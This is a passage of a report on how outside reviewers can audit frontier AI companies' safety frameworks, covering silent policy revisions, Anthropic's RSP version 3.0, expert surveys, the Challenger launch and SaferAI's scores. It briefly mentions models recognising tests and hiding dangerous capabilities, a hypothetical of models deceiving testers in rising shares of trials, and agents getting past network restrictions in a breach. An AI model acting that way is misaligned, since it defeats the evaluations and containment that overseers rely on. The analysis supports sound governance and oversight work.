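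For a compliance review, the best of the three is the text in force when the company acted. Because developers take weeks or months to test and release a model, the auditor should use the version in force when the final tests began, so that the company can't change the criterion after seeing the results. If Anthropic began those tests before 14 May, version 2.1 applies. The auditor should also report the revision as a separate finding. In the imagined case, the report might read: "Anthropic met the standard it adopted on 14 May but would not have met the one it replaced."

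A version number isn't always enough to identify the text. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a change to the spelling of a contributor's surname. But Meta narrowed version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it. Two auditors could therefore cite "version 1.1" and apply different criteria.

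### Counting unannounced changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, archived 43 framework files from the twelve developers that had published a framework, along with anything those developers had published about their revisions. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 commitments across them, including those that appeared only in the newer version.

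A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is involved, how strongly it binds, how much the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Google DeepMind changed a threshold for the acceleration of AI progress when it replaced "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "from historical rates". Meta changed a consequence when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not, because the rule still stands without the illustration.

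Zhu next asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

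strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy between version 2.2 and version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which does not, is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%. Anthropic announced, for example, that it had dropped a promise to pause training if the security for a model was not ready. It only partly announced a change to when it would test its models thoroughly. One trigger for this testing in the old policy was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model. Anthropic told readers that it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped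 the fourfold trigger. It also did not announce that it had removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Across those eight, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 material changes) and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI published no account of the other four, so they have no rate. Across all twelve, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 75% of these changes weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings, removals and moves were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

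Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%. The 75% also leaves out 173 commitments that were new to the frameworks. Together with the 76 strengthenings, these slightly outnumber the 230 weakenings, although a third of the new commitments come from a single revision by Meta.

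The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain than the overall rate. It almost disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% against 30%, so it depends on how coders separate announced changes from partly announced ones, which they found hard to do. A Claude model coded the changes first, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Those two models each reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.6 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also designed the rules. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

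During the review of disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore the better one to quote, as long as readers don't take "silent" to mean that the company said nothing at all. The strict rate also depends on the size of the unit counted. It falls to 49% if Zhu treats each section of a framework as one unit and counts it as announced when any change in it was announced.

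Some individual codes are debatable too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which Zhu codes as a silent weakening. Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It has a reasonable defence, since version 2.2 still had a separate clause on pausing training. But someone who read only the announcement would not have known that the commitment might have been weakened.

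### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Version 3.0 removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The company also moved many of its more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

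In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this argument.

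Karnofsky adds a reason that matters more to an auditor. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a strict commitment can make the evidence about compliance less reliable.

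Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit staff, dismiss critics and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the company and its staff had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

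What Anthropic promised depends on the version. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how an escape clause widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Someone who relied on the 2023 text therefore has a stronger complaint than someone who relied on the 2025 text. Version 3.0 went further than even the later clause. As Mowshowitz points out, it allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold.

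### Learning and retreat

Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks as they learn, since the first ones were largely guesswork. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work, though changing a rule just after breaking it looks bad. Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so outsiders can partly check its argument by looking at whether later evaluations used those techniques.

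A revision looks more like learning if the company's reason concerns how well the old rule worked and the new rule serves the same purpose, and more like retreat if the reason concerns what the company would give up by following the old rule. Timing also matters. Karnofsky began to push for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, and wanted to make it before the company reached the higher thresholds. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, agrees that changing the policy openly was better than changing it silently just before a release.

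Version 3.0 contains both sensible revisions and retreats. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, and replacing them with regular reports on the overall level of risk is a sensible response. Dropping the promise to pause was a retreat, even if it was the right decision, because competitors' carelessness doesn't make a model any safer. The overall pattern also suggests a retreat, with 56 existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated and only four strengthened. Experience should have shown that some rules were too lax, although if the first policy was too ambitious, as Karnofsky believes, that would explain part of the imbalance. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. They viewed the revision negatively at first but became more positive after studying it, mainly because they valued the new risk reports and the Frontier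 Safety Roadmap, a new public list of safety goals. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that the company will sometimes hold back without a binding promise. But a compliance reviewer can't count the pause as a promise kept, and releasing the models wouldn't have broken the old pause clause, since Anthropic had already dropped it.

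### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that companies list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Current rules in California and the EU require companies to explain their revisions, but a company can comply with a general explanation.

A company's written justification for a policy change can be honest without revealing what changed. In 2026 Microsoft described one revision as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". It had previously promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promised to do so at least every twelve. The reason may well be true, but readers could not tell from it whether the reviews had become more or less frequent. An entry in a list like Zhu's would give both intervals and mark the change as a weakening.

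Longer explanations don't solve this. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was 14,274 words long and had a strict rate of 67%. Google DeepMind explained a smaller revision in 358 words, with six listed items, and had the lowest strict rate of the eight, at 48%. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58). But the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes, so this is weak evidence that a partial list helps.

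A redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit, is more complete than a changelog. When Anthropic revised version 3.0 into 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history did not fully identify two of them. But the redline marked trivial edits, such as the new version number and date, in the same way, and for two of the material changes it did not show whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A company could hide a weakened commitment among hundreds of punctuation changes. Readers therefore need both a list of the material changes and a redline to check that the list is complete.

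The company would still decide which changes were material and could leave some out, but an omission from a list that claims to be complete is much easier to prove than vagueness in a blog post. Karnofsky worries that too much friction will stop companies from fixing bad policies, and wants people to judge revisions on their merits. A list would help them do that by showing them what changed.

Anthropic already does part of this. It has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest one Zhu traced. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old wording of safety goals the company has completed or significantly modified, with dates. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

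Until companies list every change, outsiders have to find them themselves. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a monitor called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits. Zhu stores a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes whenever the file does. Comparing hashes reveals a replacement immediately, but someone still has to read both versions to judge whether the change matters, which is impossible if the old version is gone. For example, Anthropic lists the changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list.

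## Deriving criteria from expert statements and commission reports

A company cannot break a promise it has already withdrawn. Anthropic's policy, for example, no longer requires the company to pause when its competitors are close behind. But most of the specialists who answered a 2023 survey agreed that AI developers should pause development if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" in a model. A reviewer could try to hold Anthropic to that recommendation instead, but would have to explain why other people's advice binds the company.

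### What the inference needs

To get from "experts recommend this practice" to "the company should have followed it", a reviewer needs five premises:

1. The practice is specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether the company followed it.
2. Experts broadly agree on it, including experts with different employers and interests.
3. They published the recommendation before the company acted, early enough for it to respond.
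4. The company could have followed the recommendation at a reasonable cost.
5. The company is bound by it for some reason. It may have endorsed the recommendation, a law may require it, or competent developers may already treat it as normal practice.

Unless the reviewer can explain why a recommendation binds the company, they have shown only that the company ignored good advice. They can still use the recommendation as an outside criterion and cite the experts' agreement to defend it. Advice can also become binding over time, as some of the Treadway Commission's 1987 recommendations on fraudulent financial reporting did in American accounting.

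The recommendation to pause had wide support and was nearly three years old when Anthropic changed its policy. But it doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause, and Anthropic disputes that one company can usefully pause alone. Anthropic was bound only by its own promise, which it has withdrawn. The survey can therefore support an argument that the new policy is inadequate, but not a finding that Anthropic broke a norm.

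Requiring earlier publication only partly guards against hindsight, because experts recommend so many things. The 2023 survey listed 50 practices, and its respondents suggested another 50, nearly all of them mentioned by only one person. After almost any accident, a reviewer could find one among those 100 that would have helped. It is fairer to choose the recommendations before looking at the company's conduct, or at least to disclose how many others the same experts made.

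### The 2023 survey of fifty practices

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). "AGI labs" was their term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They chose the experts for their publications and their roles at relevant organisations. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 replied, of whom 25 worked at AGI labs.

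On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. A majority supported 49 of the 50 practices. Seven practices, including third-party audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, had 98% support, which means all but one respondent agreed. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed third-party audits, about 54% of those invited would still have supported them.

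It is less clear what the respondents were agreeing to. They spent a median of 11 minutes on the survey and rated about 45 statements each, which leaves roughly 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was so high partly because they had worded the statements abstractly. The statements also did not specify when the labs should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have meant "now" and others "as we approach AGI". A reviewer who uses a statement as a criterion has to supply the missing details, and nobody knows how many respondents would have agreed to those.

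| What labs should do, according to the statement | Mean agreement | What a reviewer would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 1.8 | Which models are powerful, and how much access an audit requires |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | Which capabilities are dangerous enough, and what would end the pause |
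| Have a permanent board committee that oversees risk management | 1.4 | Very little |
| Have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board | 1.3 | Very little |
| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.4 | Which models, and how much notice to give |

The best candidates for criteria are therefore the duller statements in the middle of the table. A company either has a board risk committee or it doesn't. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues could find no public sign that any of the labs had such a committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. This gap wasn't a failing at the time, because the survey had only just come out, but a reviewer could fairly ask the same question about a lab in 2026.

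Lab employees supported the practices more strongly than any other group, with a mean score of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The respondents answered anonymously and did not represent their employers, so the survey can't show that any company endorsed the practices. It does weaken the defence that only outsiders who don't understand the work would ask for them.

### Later surveys

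The 2023 survey did not cover feasibility. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures, and at least 91% considered each one technically feasible. Third-party audits before deployment were considered feasible by 98%, and between 62% and 87% agreed that such audits would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Support was lower, at 51% to 78%, for third-party-set red lines that would trigger an immediate halt.

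These figures support the feasibility premise less than they seem to. Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. A company that declined to halt on its own in 2025, with no such law and with rivals close behind, could reply that the experts had judged feasibility under different conditions. Technical feasibility also leaves out cost and delay, and only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people know most about what a measure costs. The fact that another developer has already taken a measure is better evidence that it is feasible. For example, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before the model's release in March 2023. After that, OpenAI's competitors could hardly have called outside testing impossible.

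The largest of the newer surveys is about risks rather than practices. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's ratings and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds. Agreement after several rounds counts for more than agreement after one, though some people may simply drift towards the majority. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations carried on as they were. They judged that five, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, would stay above 10% even with practical countermeasures.

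The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility partly as obligation, meaning who should address a risk, so the result gives some support to the claim that developers are obliged to act, but it doesn't establish what they must do. A reviewer could use the study to check whether a safety framework covers the risks that experts consider most severe. A gap in coverage may not be the company's fault, though. For example, "competitive dynamics", the pressure to race, tied for the highest severity score, but one developer can do little about it by writing a better policy.

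There is less agreement about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and have been involved in some of the most serious recent incidents. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maps how developers manage the risks of agents. The report warns that developers and jurisdictions have converged less on these risks than on more established ones, and it calls its findings exploratory. A reviewer may therefore find many sensible recommendations for agents but should hesitate to call any of them the consensus.

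Even where several documents agree, they may not be independent. Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, answered the 2023 survey, reviewed a draft of California's 2025 report on frontier AI, co-authored the Delphi study and belongs to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is not improper, because she is an expert in a small field, but a reviewer who treats the four documents as independent will count some people's views more than once.

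### California's recommendations and the international summary of evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, around the time he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles, most of them about transparency, independent testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They took no position on any particular bill. They addressed the principles to policymakers, so if California had done nothing, it would have been the state that ignored the advice, not OpenAI or Google.

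Some passages are nevertheless specific enough to use. On outside testing, for example, Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could disclose. A reviewer can turn these into indicators and apply them to any model's system card. The report also helps show that such disclosure is feasible, since it argues that developers could become more open in some respects with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. But it undermines any claim that openness was already normal practice, because it found that the industry had "not yet coalesced around norms for transparency" and cited an index on which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

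The recommendations became binding only in part, and only through legislation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), the bill was meant to implement the report's recommendations but did not "prescribe any particular standards" for what companies must disclose. Developers must summarise how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model for catastrophic risk. The committee's summary doesn't mention payment or limits on disclosure, so a company that doesn't report these has probably followed the law but fallen short of the report's recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause to address objections.

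SB 53 also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach "industry-consensus best practices." This gives expert agreement some legal effect, but a limited one, because a company could presumably comply by describing an approach that adopts very few of these practices.

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, went further. It recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These are again proposals for the state, so nobody can fault a company for failing to meet standards the state has not yet written. If California adopts the proposals, reviewers will have much less need to reconstruct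 norms for developers there.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), aims to summarise the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a reviewer who cites it for what a company should have done must supply that normative judgement themselves.

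An expert report can supply a dated record of what people knew and what companies were doing. In February 2026, for example, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a developer releases a model in June 2026 after it behaves well in tests, without checking whether it recognised them as tests, the developer can't plausibly claim that nobody knew of the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the report before publication. To fault the developer, a reviewer also needs the premise that developers should account for known weaknesses in the tests they rely on, but few developers would want to dispute that in public.

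These two reports complement each other for a reviewer. The California report makes recommendations but found little settled practice, while the international report describes practice without judging whether it is good enough. Neither sets numerical limits, such as how often a model may deceive its users.

### What employees can testify to

Current and former employees are the only people outside management who may have seen the company's internal standard. Their public statements often mix knowledge of that standard with their own expert opinions, so a reviewer has to separate claims about what the rule was from claims about what happened and what the company ought to do.

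*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites three former OpenAI employees who spoke publicly in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had resigned "after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly". He was well placed to judge OpenAI's future conduct, but his statement contains no rule. Jan Leike, who had led the company's alignment work, complained that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, which is a claim about priorities. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models.

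Saunders's claim is the most useful of the three to an auditor, but it is evidence of a condition and needs a criterion from another source, such as the White House commitment to protect model weights, which OpenAI accepted in July 2023. The auditor would then have to establish that the weaknesses persisted after that date. Testimony about an internal standard might instead say, "Until March, every release needed the security team's signature, and after that managers stopped asking for it." Such a statement gives the rule, the period when it applied and the change, and other employees could confirm or deny it.

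Employees' statements can also be evidence of what a public promise meant. Anthropic staff reportedly told Oliver Habryka that the company's safety policy was binding. This doesn't prove that managers understood it the same way, but it makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody could have read the policy that way. The 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by current and former lab employees, instead argues for how companies should treat critics. It counts as an expert recommendation, with some extra weight because the signatories knew the workplaces they were describing.

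People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Those who stay have salaries and shares to protect, which biases their accounts in the other direction. Barkett and colleagues propose reading many accounts together and giving more weight to points on which independent accounts converge. This is sensible if the accounts are independent, but former colleagues who left within weeks of each other and read each other's posts may be repeating one observation.

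The law affects who speaks. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not break any law. SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks and protecting employees who report violations. But it protects only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents, and legislators removed an earlier version's protections for contractors.

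### The *Challenger* launch decision

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a good test of these methods because investigators eventually saw nearly everything, including the internal rules, and still disagreed about whether managers had broken them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on the freezing morning of 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint, and one of those joints leaked burning gas. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the accident and published its report that June. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later worked through the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

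| Date | What engineers learned | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, though the design allowed for no erosion | To keep flying |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The second O-ring in a joint might not seal if the first one failed | To reclassify the joint as having no reliable backup, and to waive the requirement for one |
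| Early 1984 | Erosion had happened again | To accept it up to a calculated maximum, because a more deeply damaged ring had held in tests |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past the first O-ring on the coldest launch so far, with the joints at about 53 °F (12 °C) | To treat the risk as acceptable |
| Summer 1985 | Gas had burned right through a first O-ring in a nozzle joint | To impose a formal constraint on launches, then waive it for six flights in a row |
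| 27 January 1986 | Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 °F | To launch the next morning, after Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers |

The original design required that no hot gas reach the O-rings and that each joint have a working backup. By that standard, NASA was in breach from 1981 onwards. Every later launch was a further breach, and the temperature on the final morning only made the last one worse.

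The managers look much better when judged by NASA's procedure for handling exceptions. Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but when she read NASA's rules, she found that they allowed most of the apparent violations. A waiver, for example, was an official procedure in which engineers documented a problem, analysed it and gave reasons for accepting it, and more senior people reviewed and signed the result. NASA's staff did this repeatedly. Each successful flight seemed to confirm the analysis, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

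The commission concluded that the same waivers appeared to have been "at the expense of flight safety". It also criticised managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, for trying to resolve serious problems themselves instead of reporting them upwards. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. Vaughan replied that the reporting rules, as people at NASA understood them, did not require Marshall to pass the objection on once Thiokol had withdrawn it. If she is right, this weakens the charge of rule-breaking but does not show that the rules were good. In the terms used for AI companies, NASA would largely pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review.

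The choice of which version of the rules to apply matters here as much as it did for Anthropic's policy. Every waiver changed the standard for the next flight. An auditor who applied the rules in force at each launch would have found compliance almost every time, and would have seen the drift only by comparing each decision with earlier ones.

Another possible norm is that NASA had to establish that a launch was safe. On the night of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers found that they were instead expected to prove it unsafe, which they couldn't do with the data they had. By this norm, the decision to launch was wrong even if everyone followed the reporting rules, and it would still have been wrong if the shuttle had landed safely.

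The same night shows a limit of requiring that a criterion exist before the conduct. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. NASA had no rule about O-ring temperature, so his objection was right about fair auditing, but it was a terrible reason to launch. An auditor assigning blame should ask what people had been told beforehand, but someone deciding whether to launch should listen to a good warning whenever it arrives.

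### Normalisation of deviance at AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to AI developers. They draw four mechanisms from *Challenger*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and argue that all four now operate at frontier laboratories. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, past success gives false assurance, information gets stuck inside the organisation (which they call structural secrecy), and independent oversight erodes.

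They define normalisation of deviance as a process by which a practice that violates safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. Showing that this is happening requires a norm, a practice that departs from it, and evidence that people came to accept the departure. Several of their claims don't require any of this because they describe present conditions: companies compete hard, safety researchers may lack the authority to stop a release, and developers largely test their own models. These claims can be true, and worrying, at a company that has never lowered a standard.

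Other claims do need an earlier norm, such as the claim that the burden of proof "has shifted" towards those who argue for caution. NASA had a documented practice of establishing safety before flight, so Vaughan could show the shift. For AI, Barkett and colleagues cite four works, three of which date from 2018 or earlier, before the companies in question were selling chatbots. Those works can explain why a race might shift the burden of proof, but they can't show that a laboratory once required proof of safety and later stopped, and it may never have required such proof.

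The claim that oversight is eroding has a similar problem. The US aviation regulator built up a certification system over decades, then let Boeing's employees do much of the work. Barkett and colleagues describe the governance of AI as "embryonic", so it can't have eroded very far. They partly recognise this, arguing that where no mature standard exists, practices that would otherwise count as deviant "simply become the standard". This may be more dangerous than drift, since there is no older rule to point to. But they are then claiming that the standard is too low, using a criterion from aviation and nuclear power. To defend that outside criterion, they have to argue that AI is similar enough to those industries.

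At least two other sources would provide a better norm from which laboratories might have deviated, and one is the companies' own earlier promises. Barkett and colleagues suggest tracking revisions to safety frameworks, and Zhu's count of weakened and strengthened commitments already provides much of the data they ask for. They expect revisions that reflect learning to follow new safety information, and revisions that reflect normalisation to follow competitors' moves. This is a reasonable test, though version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would be hard to classify because the reasons for it were mixed. Someone would have to code each clause separately and match it to dated events.

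Respondents to the 2023 survey, the other source, supported containing models with dangerous capabilities, for instance by cutting them off from outside networks, with a mean score of 1.3. In the Hugging Face breach of 2026, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions. Barkett and colleagues cite this as evidence that false assurance is no longer a hypothetical concern. The breach was certainly a failure of containment by a standard that experts had endorsed three years earlier. Whether it was also normalisation depends on what the staff thought. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If they noticed it repeatedly and decided that it was tolerable, that would resemble the O-rings. If they failed to connect a few odd readings, they missed a warning, which is also bad but is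 not normalisation.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They concede that safety staff departures and policy revisions could reflect either normalisation or honest learning, and that complete evidence tends to exist only after a disaster. They chose their three cases because each had ended in a thoroughly investigated failure, so the cases can't show how often organisations with the same features avoid disaster. The review they cite of 33 studies, covering industries from oil to healthcare, found the dynamics in every sector, which suggests that drift is common but not that it usually ends in catastrophe.

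Their strongest claim for an auditor's purposes is that a company can complete every safety process and still become less safe. *Challenger* supports this claim well, and the claim doesn't depend on finding a broken rule. To test it on a developer, an outsider could read the company's system cards in order, much as Vaughan did with NASA's flight reviews. If the company reported in one card that a model deceived its testers in 1% of trials and called this acceptable, then accepted 2% in the next card and 4% in the one after, the outsider could see the drift without a leaked memo, as long as the company had kept the test the same.

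## Comparison with criteria set by outside parties

A series of system cards can show that a company now accepts four times as much deception as it used to, but not whether the original amount was too much. To judge that, a reviewer needs a standard from outside the company. Several organisations have written such criteria for AI developers, and some publish new scores every six or twelve months.

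Outside assessors all start with a view of good practice, which may come from another industry, research or the law. They divide it into criteria, decide how much each one counts and which documents to read, and then score every company the same way.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has written the most detailed criteria for safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and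 who checks them. Within each group, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it considered more important.

One criterion, for example, requires the company to state the most risk it is willing to accept. A good answer might be "less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would count as either.

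SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A score of 25% means that the framework partly covers the point with little detail, and 75% means that it covers the point well with minor gaps. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". SaferAI published a suggestion for improvement with every score.

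| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
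| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18%. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. On looking for new kinds of risk, nine scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because most companies described research they hoped to do.

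These scores measure what a company has written down. SaferAI checked whether a framework contained a process and did not try to judge its quality, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold that is far too high. The scores are also less precise than they look. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed everything. No two people scored the same items independently, so there is no measure of how closely they would have agreed.

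### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates what it calls the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had published on each criterion. It uses this figure to answer an objection that a company scoring 18% could raise, that nobody could do much better in such a young industry. The following example shows how the calculation works, using three of the governance criteria with equal weights and only two companies.

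| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| External audits | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Average | 53% | 47% | 80% |

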